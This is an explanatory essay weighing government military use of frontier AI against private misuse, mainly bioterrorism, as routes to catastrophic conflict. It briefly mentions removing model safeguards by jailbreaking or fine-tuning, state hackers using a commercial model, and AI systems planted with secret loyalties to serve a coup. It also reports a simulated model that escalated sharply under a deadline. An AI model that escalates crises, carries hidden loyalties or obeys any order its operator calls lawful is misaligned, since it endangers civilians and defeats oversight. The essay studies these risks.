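# Government use or private misuse of frontier AI: which carries the larger risk of catastrophic conflict

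## The two kinds of use and what is being compared

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use them, and almost anyone with an internet connection can too. Writers on AI risk describe two ways this use could contribute to killing on a very large scale. A government might rely on a model in a crisis or a war, with few limits from the company that supplied it. Or people without state backing might use a model to carry out an attack they could not have managed without it. People disagree about which is the larger danger, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

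Both kinds of use already happen, but on a much smaller scale. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced models for American agencies that work with classified material. Its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, lists strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their uses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a safeguards standard proposed by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used models in combat and day-to-day operations.

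Government use means use by a state's armed forces, intelligence services or other agencies, openly or covertly. Private misuse means harmful use by individuals or groups acting without a state's direction. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and does damage on its own fits neither category, though many of the documents quoted below also cover that danger.

### Frontier, hosted, open-weight, unrestricted

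Frontier models are commonly defined by either their capabilities or the computing power used to train them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capabilities and sets no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of a Californian statute on large AI developers, sets a threshold of more than 10^26 operations in training. This threshold is easier to check, but a model trained with less computing power may still be very capable, and the legislature noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The capability definition is more useful for comparing dangers, since an attacker or a staff officer gains from what the model does, regardless of the computing power used to train it.

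The next distinction is who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users only send it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access between the two, with one sharp break at the point where people download the weights. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can, at little cost, bypass the built-in safeguards with cleverly worded requests (jailbreaking) or remove them by training the model a little further on new data (fine-tuning).

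"Unrestricted" is the slipperiest word in the debate, because it can mean at least three things that do not always go together:

- The model refuses fewer requests.
- The supplier sets no usage rules of its own.
- The supplier cannot see what the user does.

The Claude Gov models are unrestricted only in the first sense, and only partly. Anthropic says that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. The US military has sought contracts that allow "all lawful purposes", under which the law would limit use but the supplier's policy would not. That standard does not by itself change what the model refuses. A fresh copy of downloaded weights usually still refuses some requests until somebody trains the refusals out, but no supplier monitors its use. It may still come with rules. Meta's licence prohibited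 military use, but Chinese military users allegedly worked with its models, as Özcan and colleagues recount. A rule that nobody can monitor is still a restriction on paper, so calling a model "unrestricted" is ambiguous unless critics specify which of the three senses they mean.

### Who acts, and how they reach the model

Crossing the kind of actor with the kind of access gives nine cells.

| Who acts | Public hosted service | Government version | Downloaded weights |
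|---|---|---|---|
| State | State hackers or analysts using ordinary accounts; the provider can notice and cut them off | Agencies working under contract, often on classified systems | Agencies running a model on their own machines, with no supplier involved |
| Group | Militants or criminals with ordinary accounts; refusals and monitoring apply | No legitimate access; would need theft or help from inside | A cell running an altered model on bought or rented computers |
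| Individual | A lone attacker asking a chatbot for help | An insider abusing access for private ends | A lone attacker with an altered model, limited by skill and equipment |

People who fear government use mostly have the top middle cell in mind, while those who fear private misuse mostly mean the lower two cells on the right. The two sides therefore differ over both the actor and the access, and an argument about one can easily be mistaken for an argument about the other. For example, the fact that nobody can recall released weights concerns access, and it applies to an army as much as to a terrorist. That states have the missiles is a point about actors, which holds whether the state signed a contract or downloaded the weights.

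The top right cell is often overlooked. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on classified machines cut off from every outside network, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. If that is right, a supplier that refuses a military contract withholds its best model from the armed forces but cannot stop them from using AI. How much the refusal hampers them depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

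State hackers who use a public AI service don't match what either side has in mind. In the GTG-1002 hacking campaign, operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercial product. This is government use by the definitions above, but the hackers got access the same way any private customer would, and the safeguards that could stop them are the ones that people worried about private misuse want to strengthen. Anyone who counts such cases as evidence about "misuse" in general, and then applies the count to lone terrorists, is using evidence from one row of the grid to judge another.

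Developers' safety policies cover the two kinds of use unevenly. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor linked to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert", and Google DeepMind's lists "well-resourced state actors" under cyberattacks. The policy of Magic, a smaller developer, is unusually specific about one attacker, who has the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. None of the descriptions names the armed forces or agencies of the developer's own country. Zhang also notes that the major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have largely published no such descriptions, so there is least public documentation for the models that developers cannot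 withdraw after release.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic conflict here means war, deliberate attack or repression that kills a million people or more. This threshold is a convention, and the literature uses many others. AGORA's text of SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 uses nearly the same figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers dangerous capabilities, reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition may change, since The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the document.

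Academic definitions set higher thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives "several million fatalities" and severe disruption of the global order as examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) refers to roughly 10% of the world's population being affected, though not necessarily killed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, asked about the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *#200*. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million deaths, sixteen million times the Californian figure.

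The choice of death threshold probably favors one answer before any evidence is considered. Many private attacks have killed 50 or more people without help from AI. Hardly anything except a major nuclear war or a pandemic could kill 800 million in five years, and at that threshold nuclear-armed states are a major part of the risk. A forecast for one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the answer at another.

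Some definitions also deliberately leave out government use. The Californian law excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* acknowledges that military uses carry serious risks but leaves them outside its scope. There are sensible reasons for both choices (a state legislature has little say over the Pentagon), but such documents discuss mostly terrorists and hackers because of their scope, so their focus doesn't show how the two dangers compare. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a related complaint, that industry frameworks concentrate on the misuse of advanced capabilities at the expense of other hazards, although the neglected hazards it describes are mainly ones like discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms.

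### Expected harm, and three questions about it

The usual way to put the two routes on one scale is to estimate expected harm over some period:

$$H = N \times p \times D$$

$N$ is the number of crises (for governments) or attempts (for private attackers), $p$ is the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. A full estimate adds up this product over every type of crisis or attempt. History gives some hold on $N$ through base rates, meaning how often events of the given kind have happened before. AI's contribution is the difference between the world with AI (subscript 1) and the same world without it (subscript 0):

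$$\Delta H = N_1 p_1 D_1 - N_0 p_0 D_0$$

AI can change any of the three factors. Staff may use a decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes targets or options to a human who decides. If they accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, the chance of escalation to more violent or threatening action may rise. For a private attacker, the central quantity is uplift, which is how much a model raises the chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools the person already had. AI can also lower a factor, as when a model reduces $p$ by helping an officer recognise a false alarm.

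For private attackers, $p$ is the product of the chances of passing each step, because an attack takes many steps and each can fail. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used this idea to model biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More*. They assumed that the chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and that there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. If an attack does occur in this model, a strong actor is the likely source, but weak actors can quickly overtake strong ones as the number of necessary steps falls. A rough calculation shows why small aids can matter. Someone with a 50% chance at each of ten steps completes all ten about once in a thousand tries. At 70% per step, the figure is about 28 in a thousand. None of this measures how likely an attack is, since the model's result takes the attack as given and rests on assumed curves.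 The result also applies only to biological attacks.

A catalytic conflict, which is a war between states that a third party sets off, is hard to classify in this comparison. A private group might start one with a forged message or a cyberattack, while armies do the killing. Such a war can be classed as either government use or private misuse, but it must be counted only once.

The formula helps separate three questions that people often merge: which route has the higher total risk, where AI increases the risk more, and where one more safeguard would reduce it more. The following example uses invented numbers for a ten-year period.

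| | Government use | Private misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Crises or attempts | 5 | 200 |
| Chance of catastrophe in each, without AI | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe in each, with AI | 1.1 in 100 | 20 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 20 million | 5 million |
| Expected deaths without AI | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths with AI | 1,100,000 | 200,000 |
| AI's addition | 100,000 | 190,000 |

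Total risk is more than five times higher in the government column than in the private column, but AI adds almost twice as much risk in the private column. Both sides of the debate could accept every figure in the table and still disagree, because one side compares total risk and the other compares the risk AI adds.

Comparing safeguards also requires an estimate of how much of the added risk each would remove. Suppose that requiring a second officer to check a model's advice independently would prevent 80% of the expected deaths that AI adds through government use, or 80,000. Suppose also that stricter refusals on hosted services would prevent only 20% of those it adds through private misuse, or 38,000, because most attackers would switch to downloaded models that are nearly as good. The military rule would then prevent more expected deaths. If the downloadable models instead lagged so far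 behind that they were little help, the same refusals might prevent 90%, or 171,000, which is more than the military rule would, without any change in the table.

In practice, the entries for the world without AI are the hardest to fill. Evaluators call the risk a model adds to what was already possible its marginal risk, and Zhang notes that the shared baselines needed to measure it are often difficult to establish. A new hosted model adds less risk if a similar one is already free to download. The Californian law applies a version of this idea by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Raman and colleagues also recommend measuring added risk against a base case, but warn that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and tend to yield a very broad plausible range.

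The best safeguard does not have to concern AI either. In the invented table, AI adds 100,000 expected deaths on the government side, so no rule about military AI can prevent more than that. A crisis hotline between two capitals that made every crisis 10% less likely to end in catastrophe would prevent 110,000.

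## Arguments that government use is the larger danger

People who fear government use more than private misuse often start from the weapons states already own. The United States has about 3,700 nuclear warheads and China about 600, by the count in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Either country could kill a million people without AI. A terrorist would need AI's help to build a weapon, but in a nuclear-armed state AI would only have to tip a decision toward launching one. The academic papers on this side mostly begin with surveillance and targeting, which would take further steps to lead to a catastrophe.

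### Surveillance and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policy debate has focused too narrowly on the risk that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a risk they call hypothetical. This focus has led to reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to proposals to keep model weights private. (Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a US research institute, and Meredith Whittaker at the messaging service Signal.)

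Their next premise is that such controls do nothing about military use. Almost no model had crossed the computing threshold when they wrote, and smaller models could match larger ones. They don't expect keeping weights private to help much either, because attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a model. That seems too strong, since a model trained on another model's answers is an imitation, and possibly a poor one.

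They say general-purpose models are already entering military intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Many of their examples were sales pitches. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources, and the data company Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command an "AI ammo-factory". Later reporting supports this premise, however. In March 2026 NBC News reported that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran, in a story that the AI Now Institute lists on its website.

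The paper then argues that errors in this work kill people. Its evidence is Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that Israel used in Gaza and that the authors link to a large civilian death toll. They concede that none of the three is a general-purpose model, so the claim about frontier models relies on an analogy. The last premise is that errors can escalate a conflict, even between nuclear-armed states. The authors cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often favoured escalation, but they don't explain how a wrongly chosen target would start a larger war.

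If all of this holds, models used in targeting endanger civilians now while policymakers focus on other risks. That is a serious charge, but it isn't a claim about a million deaths. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers. For bad targeting alone to kill a million people in a campaign of that size, the average strike would have to kill about a hundred. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires either a way for targeting errors to cause war between heavily armed states, or a government that wants to kill on a huge scale and uses models to find its victims. The paper partly supports the second possibility by describing how personal data inside commercial models could feed target lists, but it doesn't estimate the risk from either. Khlaaf is wary of catastrophe claims anyway. In an article on human extinction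 that the AI Now Institute listed in September 2026, she insisted that scientific claims be falsifiable.

### Related complaints

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examine how much failure armed forces will accept. Safety engineers normally work to thresholds that society has agreed on. One standard scale has four grades, the strictest allowing at most one failure in 10,000 uses of a safety function and the loosest up to one in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no such agreed thresholds, so AI companies set their own, and that talk of an arms race with China and of "existential" risk excuses a lower bar. They criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to evaluate general-purpose models, for testing broad capabilities instead of fitness for a particular military job. Because they count alarm about catastrophe among the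 causes of danger, their paper is an odd source for an argument based on the risk of catastrophe.

One objection to military caution is that it lets a rival get ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command "increasingly essential" to military strength. (Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, the company behind the ammo-factory pitch.) Khlaaf and Myers West respond that hurried adoption may itself put the United States behind, because commercial models have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit, such as poisoned training data. A lead in unreliable systems gives a rival little advantage, so who is right depends on how well the systems work in combat, which neither paper measures.

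Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, also think that policy focuses on the wrong thing, but they don't dismiss chemical and biological weapons, which their proposed tests cover alongside cyberattacks and military functions such as target recognition. They object to treating computing power as a measure of danger. Ukraine's military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and runs them on modest hardware. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie argue that cheap systems like these can destroy very expensive ones, which upsets old assumptions about deterrence and the control of escalation.

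If they are right, the military AI that matters most is narrow and task-specific. That supports the fear of government use in general, but it weakens the case for worrying about unrestricted frontier models. Even if a frontier developer refused every military contract, militaries would still have the small targeting models.

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay in TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) make the related complaint that safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. They also want separate tests for chemical weapons and explosives, which involve different technical steps from a virus. The essay gives some support to the government-use argument, but it doesn't say that states are the larger threat, and a neglected danger can still be small.

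### When AI only has to change a decision

The premise about existing weapons is true of the nine nuclear-armed states, but it is little help in judging what AI adds, because those states have warheads with or without AI. AI's contribution depends on how often it changes a decision and whether those changes make conflict more or less likely.

AI Frontiers gives several reasons to think that AI will not decide to launch nuclear weapons. There is no training data on nuclear wars, and an opponent might manipulate a model's inputs. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has that authority. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military,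 none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because armed forces are unlikely to advertise for help with launch authority. The commentary's main argument is that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the biggest decision of their lives.

These are good reasons to doubt that a state will delegate the launch decision to AI, but they do less to show that AI won't influence it. If one person can order a launch, misleading that person may be enough to cause one. A president who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch may still read a summary that an analyst wrote with one. The same commentary reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online.

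The influence could also be good. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI may reduce mistaken identification of targets, and describes systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians. Similar tools might help an officer recognise a false alarm. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends partly on how rarely crises end in catastrophe:

$$p_1 - p_0 = a(1-p_0) - b\,p_0$$

As before, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances that a crisis ends in catastrophe without and with AI. The new terms are $a$, the chance that AI causes catastrophe in a crisis that would have ended safely, and $b$, the chance that it prevents catastrophe in a crisis that would have ended in one. If $p_0$ is 1 in 100, $b$ must be at least 99 times as large as $a$ for AI to do no net harm. For example, if AI caused catastrophe in one in a thousand of the safe crises, it would have to prevent it in about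 one in ten of the dangerous ones to keep $p_1$ from exceeding $p_0$.

This asymmetry favours the pessimists, since there are many more safe crises that could go wrong than dangerous ones that could be defused. But most crises never come close to war, so $a$ could be tiny, though nobody has measured either number.

### Less time and worse advice

Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response. AI Frontiers argues that AI-guided hypersonic glide weapons cut this to under 10 minutes, because they manoeuvre around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. With less time, officers check less, and someone is more likely to act on a false alarm. Leaders under pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days, and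 leaders had time to drop them.

A country whose satellites can detect the heat of a launch probably loses less warning, whatever path the weapon takes afterwards. More importantly for this comparison, the guidance software in a missile isn't a frontier model, so banning chatbots from every headquarters would not change this danger.

Frontier models could also shorten decisions by speeding up conventional war. If software proposes targets in seconds, commanders may feel they have to approve them just as quickly, especially if they expect the enemy to do the same. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that humans could start a conflict that then escalates at machine speed, beyond their control. But faster analysis could also give commanders and their staff more time to think. Deadlines may also affect the advice that models give. In simulated crises described by Computer Weekly, OpenAI's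 GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained until the researchers set a deadline, and then it escalated sharply.

In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes military targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Even small error rates add up quickly in such a chain if nobody catches the mistakes. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time.

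Armed forces usually answer that a human reviews the result. In a statement on the AI Now Institute's website, Khlaaf argues that this makes little practical difference, because people tend to accept what the machine recommends. A model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is, she says, too unreliable to advise the person who fires. This doesn't quite follow. If a tenth of a model's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, 2% get through. If the reviewer catches only 10% of them, 9% get through and Khlaaf is nearly right. The whole dispute turns on that catch rate, and it will vary with training, workload and time. (Her statement also says that these models are often only 50% accurate, but it gives no source and doesn't say at what task.)

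Legal review is another possible check. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon or method of warfare. Gupta and Reddie think that an AI system counts as a means of warfare when armed forces use it for something like target recognition. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that AI is not itself a weapon but a support function. They say this to counter the comparison with nuclear arms, but a defence ministry could make the same claim to keep advisory software out of a weapons review. Even a thorough review covers whether forces can use the system lawfully, for instance whether they can tell soldiers from civilians, but not whether the system makes war more likely.

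### Fear of a disarming strike

The routes to war described so far mostly involve models that work badly, while others require AI that works extremely well. It is hard to fear both in the same system at the same time, but the two fears may apply at different times or to different tasks.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways advanced AI might remove it. Better analysis of sensor data could reveal the locations of submarines or mobile launchers, and much better missile defence could intercept any missiles launched in retaliation.

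A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate may act without proof. Its leaders might put more weapons on alert, give local commanders permission to fire, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Each step makes the arsenal harder to destroy but easier to use by mistake. In a crisis, they might even strike first to avoid losing their weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation lists both the loss of confidence in retaliation and an increase in false alarms among the risks of military AI. The two are worse together, since a country prepared to launch quickly has less time to recognize a false alarm.

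Deterrence is fairly robust even when a disarming attack partly succeeds, however. An attack that destroyed 95% of China's roughly 600 warheads would leave about 30, enough to kill millions if China could deliver them to cities. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of finding almost every warhead, and would need a defence that stopped the rest. China has also deterred the United States for decades with far fewer warheads. It therefore looks much harder to build a real disarming capability than to make a state fear one, though that fear alone could lead to the risky alert measures.

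### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

The same fear could lead a state to attack before a rival's AI is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate everyone else. A state that expected a rival to gain such control could see sabotage as self-defence. It might begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil the training of the rival's models, and finally bomb the rival's data centres. If both states had nuclear weapons, one nuclear power would then be bombing another's territory.

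The idea of preventive attack is old. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the precedents also show governments holding back.

The temptation may be stronger with AI, because leaders can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Even with weapons that could be counted, Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and neither existed. AI Frontiers adds that policymakers treat falling behind in AI as a total loss. Falling behind mattered less in older arms races. Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and remained a serious naval opponent.

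Hendrycks and colleagues present the threat of sabotage mainly as a source of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state refrains from trying to seize dominance because it knows that others would sabotage the attempt. To keep the threat from leading to war, they recommend that states signal clearly which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and be open enough for rivals to see what is going on inside them.

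*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to last. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage the projects. Today a frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. If that changed, governments would have to guess which projects were threats, and they could bomb a harmless one by mistake.

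This route fits the label "government use" only loosely. States would carry out the attack, but the project that provoked it could belong to a private company whose model no army had used. Rules on what soldiers may do with AI wouldn't prevent such an attack, though credible limits on the AI race might.

### Seizing power at home

Catastrophic conflict also includes repression, and governments can use AI against their own people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case. Seizing power by force has always required many helpers, and soldiers or officials can refuse. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state might replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. People inside an AI project might give a system a secret loyalty that becomes apparent only after an army has deployed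 it. Or a few officials or executives might keep the best AI capabilities in strategy, weapons design and hacking to themselves and use them to gain power gradually.

All of this assumes AI that can do the work of a large part of an army or a civil service, which is well beyond drafting intelligence summaries. The conspirators might also be company executives acting for themselves, in which case the coup would be private misuse until they captured the state.

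A coup would kill a million people only if resistance grew into civil war or the new rulers killed or starved people on a vast scale. Governments did such things in the twentieth century with paper files and willing subordinates, so AI isn't necessary. But AI might reduce the need for willing subordinates and help such a regime last longer. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to dislodge.

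The best reply is that a model, like a soldier, can refuse an order. Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to set rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their capabilities among several parties. The risk of a coup depends heavily on which restrictions a government's model lacks. A model that refuses less when it reads classified documents poses little danger, but one that carries out any order its operator calls lawful could replace soldiers who would refuse.

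### State weapons programmes

Governments might also use AI to develop new weapons. In biology they start far ahead of a lone attacker, because they already have laboratories and trained staff. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, considers this the most serious concern today, according to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek summary of a Guardian analysis. She thinks AI strengthens existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it.

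There is a little evidence that this is happening. According to the same summary, Anthropic announced in September that scientists in unnamed countries had tried, in five cases, to use its Claude models for research that may have involved dangerous viruses or toxins. In one case, researchers planned experiments to adapt a highly pathogenic bird flu virus to mammals. According to enikos.gr's summary of *New York Times* reporting, the requests appear to have come from state laboratories. They weren't necessarily for weapons work, since scientists also study such changes to prepare for a pandemic. And if states were behind the requests, they were using a commercial product, as the GTG-1002 hackers did.

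The added danger may still be modest. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. He is more concerned about models designed specifically for biological research. Governments also have reason not to release a contagious disease that could spread to their own people, though this wouldn't prevent a laboratory accident. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study of lone attackers, says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis, so its findings can't settle whether government use or private misuse is the larger danger.

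Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Losing power and water for long enough could kill a great many people, but a cyberattack alone probably wouldn't kill a million. Retaliation is a more plausible cause of that many deaths. If hackers break into the network that controls a country's nuclear forces, even just to spy, its leaders may mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming strike.

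## Arguments that private misuse is the larger danger

States have reasons to avoid biological attacks besides the danger to their own people. The think tank CNAS (2024) considers states unlikely to launch large attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups may not care about these drawbacks, and CNAS notes their "unnerving track record" of attempts.

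People who fear private misuse more start from this difference and add that private actors far outnumber governments, that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that a contagious disease can kill far more people than an attacker could reach by any other means. These claims are much stronger together than apart. For example, almost anyone can buy a kitchen knife, including the few people who want to kill as many others as they can, but a knife can kill only the people within reach.

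The argument that private misuse is the larger danger is mostly about biological weapons. No lone attacker with guns or explosives has come anywhere near killing a million people, and a private cyberattack would probably kill that many only by starting a war.

### The vulnerable world

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls are white or grey, representing useful or mixed inventions, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

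Nick Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and can't keep it secret for long. Even if the US government bans physics research, students will speculate about the reason for the ban, and some will guess right. Governments can't confiscate all the glass and batteries either, so many cities are destroyed. By luck rather than policy, real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

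Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
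- Motives vary widely, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

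Deterrence may fail because of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want everyone dead, including themselves. Nuclear deterrence works, to the extent that it does, because leaders want their countries to survive, so it can't deter people who don't want anyone to survive.

How easy is too easy depends on the damage that each success does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they end up with one bulky, fairly small nuclear device, most cities might well escape destruction even in a world where any such team could do this. If the same effort gives them a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. The difference comes from growth. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round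 of infection and a billion in the thirtieth. (Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour.)

Those who cite Bostrom's paper to argue that private actors are the main danger use only part of it. Another of his black balls is a "safe first strike", a technology that gives powerful states a strong incentive to attack first, much like the disarming strike that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. Easy-to-build bombs are dangerous because a few people have very unusual values, but a frightened leader with ordinary motives might order a safe first strike. The paper doesn't rank the two dangers.

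Bostrom wrote before today's chatbots. AI matters to his argument because it might make a very hard task only moderately hard. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, described the use of jailbroken or open-source models to design biological weapons as "a real and genuine threat", according to The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*. These are informed opinions, but they don't establish how much help novices would get or how many would then succeed.

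The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already visible, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who doesn't say that. In his imaginary history, deaths per attacker would have stayed flat until somebody discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

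### Weights that nobody can recall

Because a developer loses control of a model once people download its weights, any mistake in the tests before release is permanent.

Suppose that a model gives all the world's attackers together a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the provider of a hosted model notices after a year and withdraws it, the total risk is 1%. With public weights, the risk over twenty years is

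$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The yearly chance of misuse may also rise, because users find better ways to remove refusals and connect the model to better tools. A model that gave testers no dangerous help at release could be more useful to an attacker five years later.

Restraint by most developers doesn't solve the problem. If ten developers could each build such a model, and each independently had a 10% chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%. Similarly, in Bostrom's imaginary history, a single opponent of the ban on physics research could publish the secret discovery.

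But a permanently released model may not stay dangerous. Bostrom says vulnerabilities can close once protection becomes affordable. If better vaccines and disease surveillance made the model's help useless after three years, the total risk in the example would be about 3% instead of 18%.

Publicly releasing model weights probably increases the risk from private groups more than the risk from governments. Armies can download the weights too, but a large state can also train its own model, buy one under contract or steal one. A terrorist cell without public weights has to rely on a hosted service that may refuse or report it. The exception is a small state without much AI industry, which may gain as much from a free model as any private group.

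### How the number of steps changes the likely attacker

Private attackers outnumber governments, but governments have more skill and money. Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain model weighs these advantages against each other for biological attacks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes the chain as running from the intention to attack, through producing and testing an agent, to releasing it.

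Let $s(x)$ be the model's S-shaped curve, the chance that an actor with power $x$ (meaning skill, money and equipment) passes any one step, independently of the others. The number of actors falls as power grows, following a power law. If the chain has $N$ steps, the expected number of successful attackers with power $x$ is then proportional to

$$x^{-\alpha}\, s(x)^{N}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly actors become rarer. The first factor favours the weak and the second favours the strong. A large $N$ makes the second factor matter more, which is why strong actors dominate long chains and weak ones can overtake them on short ones.

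To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose ten strong actors each have a 0.9 chance of passing each step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.3 chance. The expected number of successes in each group is the number of actors times each actor's chance of passing every step.

| | Successes by 10 strong actors | Successes by 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 3.5 | 0.06 |
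| Five steps | 5.9 | 24 |
| Ten steps, with AI raising the weak actors' chance to 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

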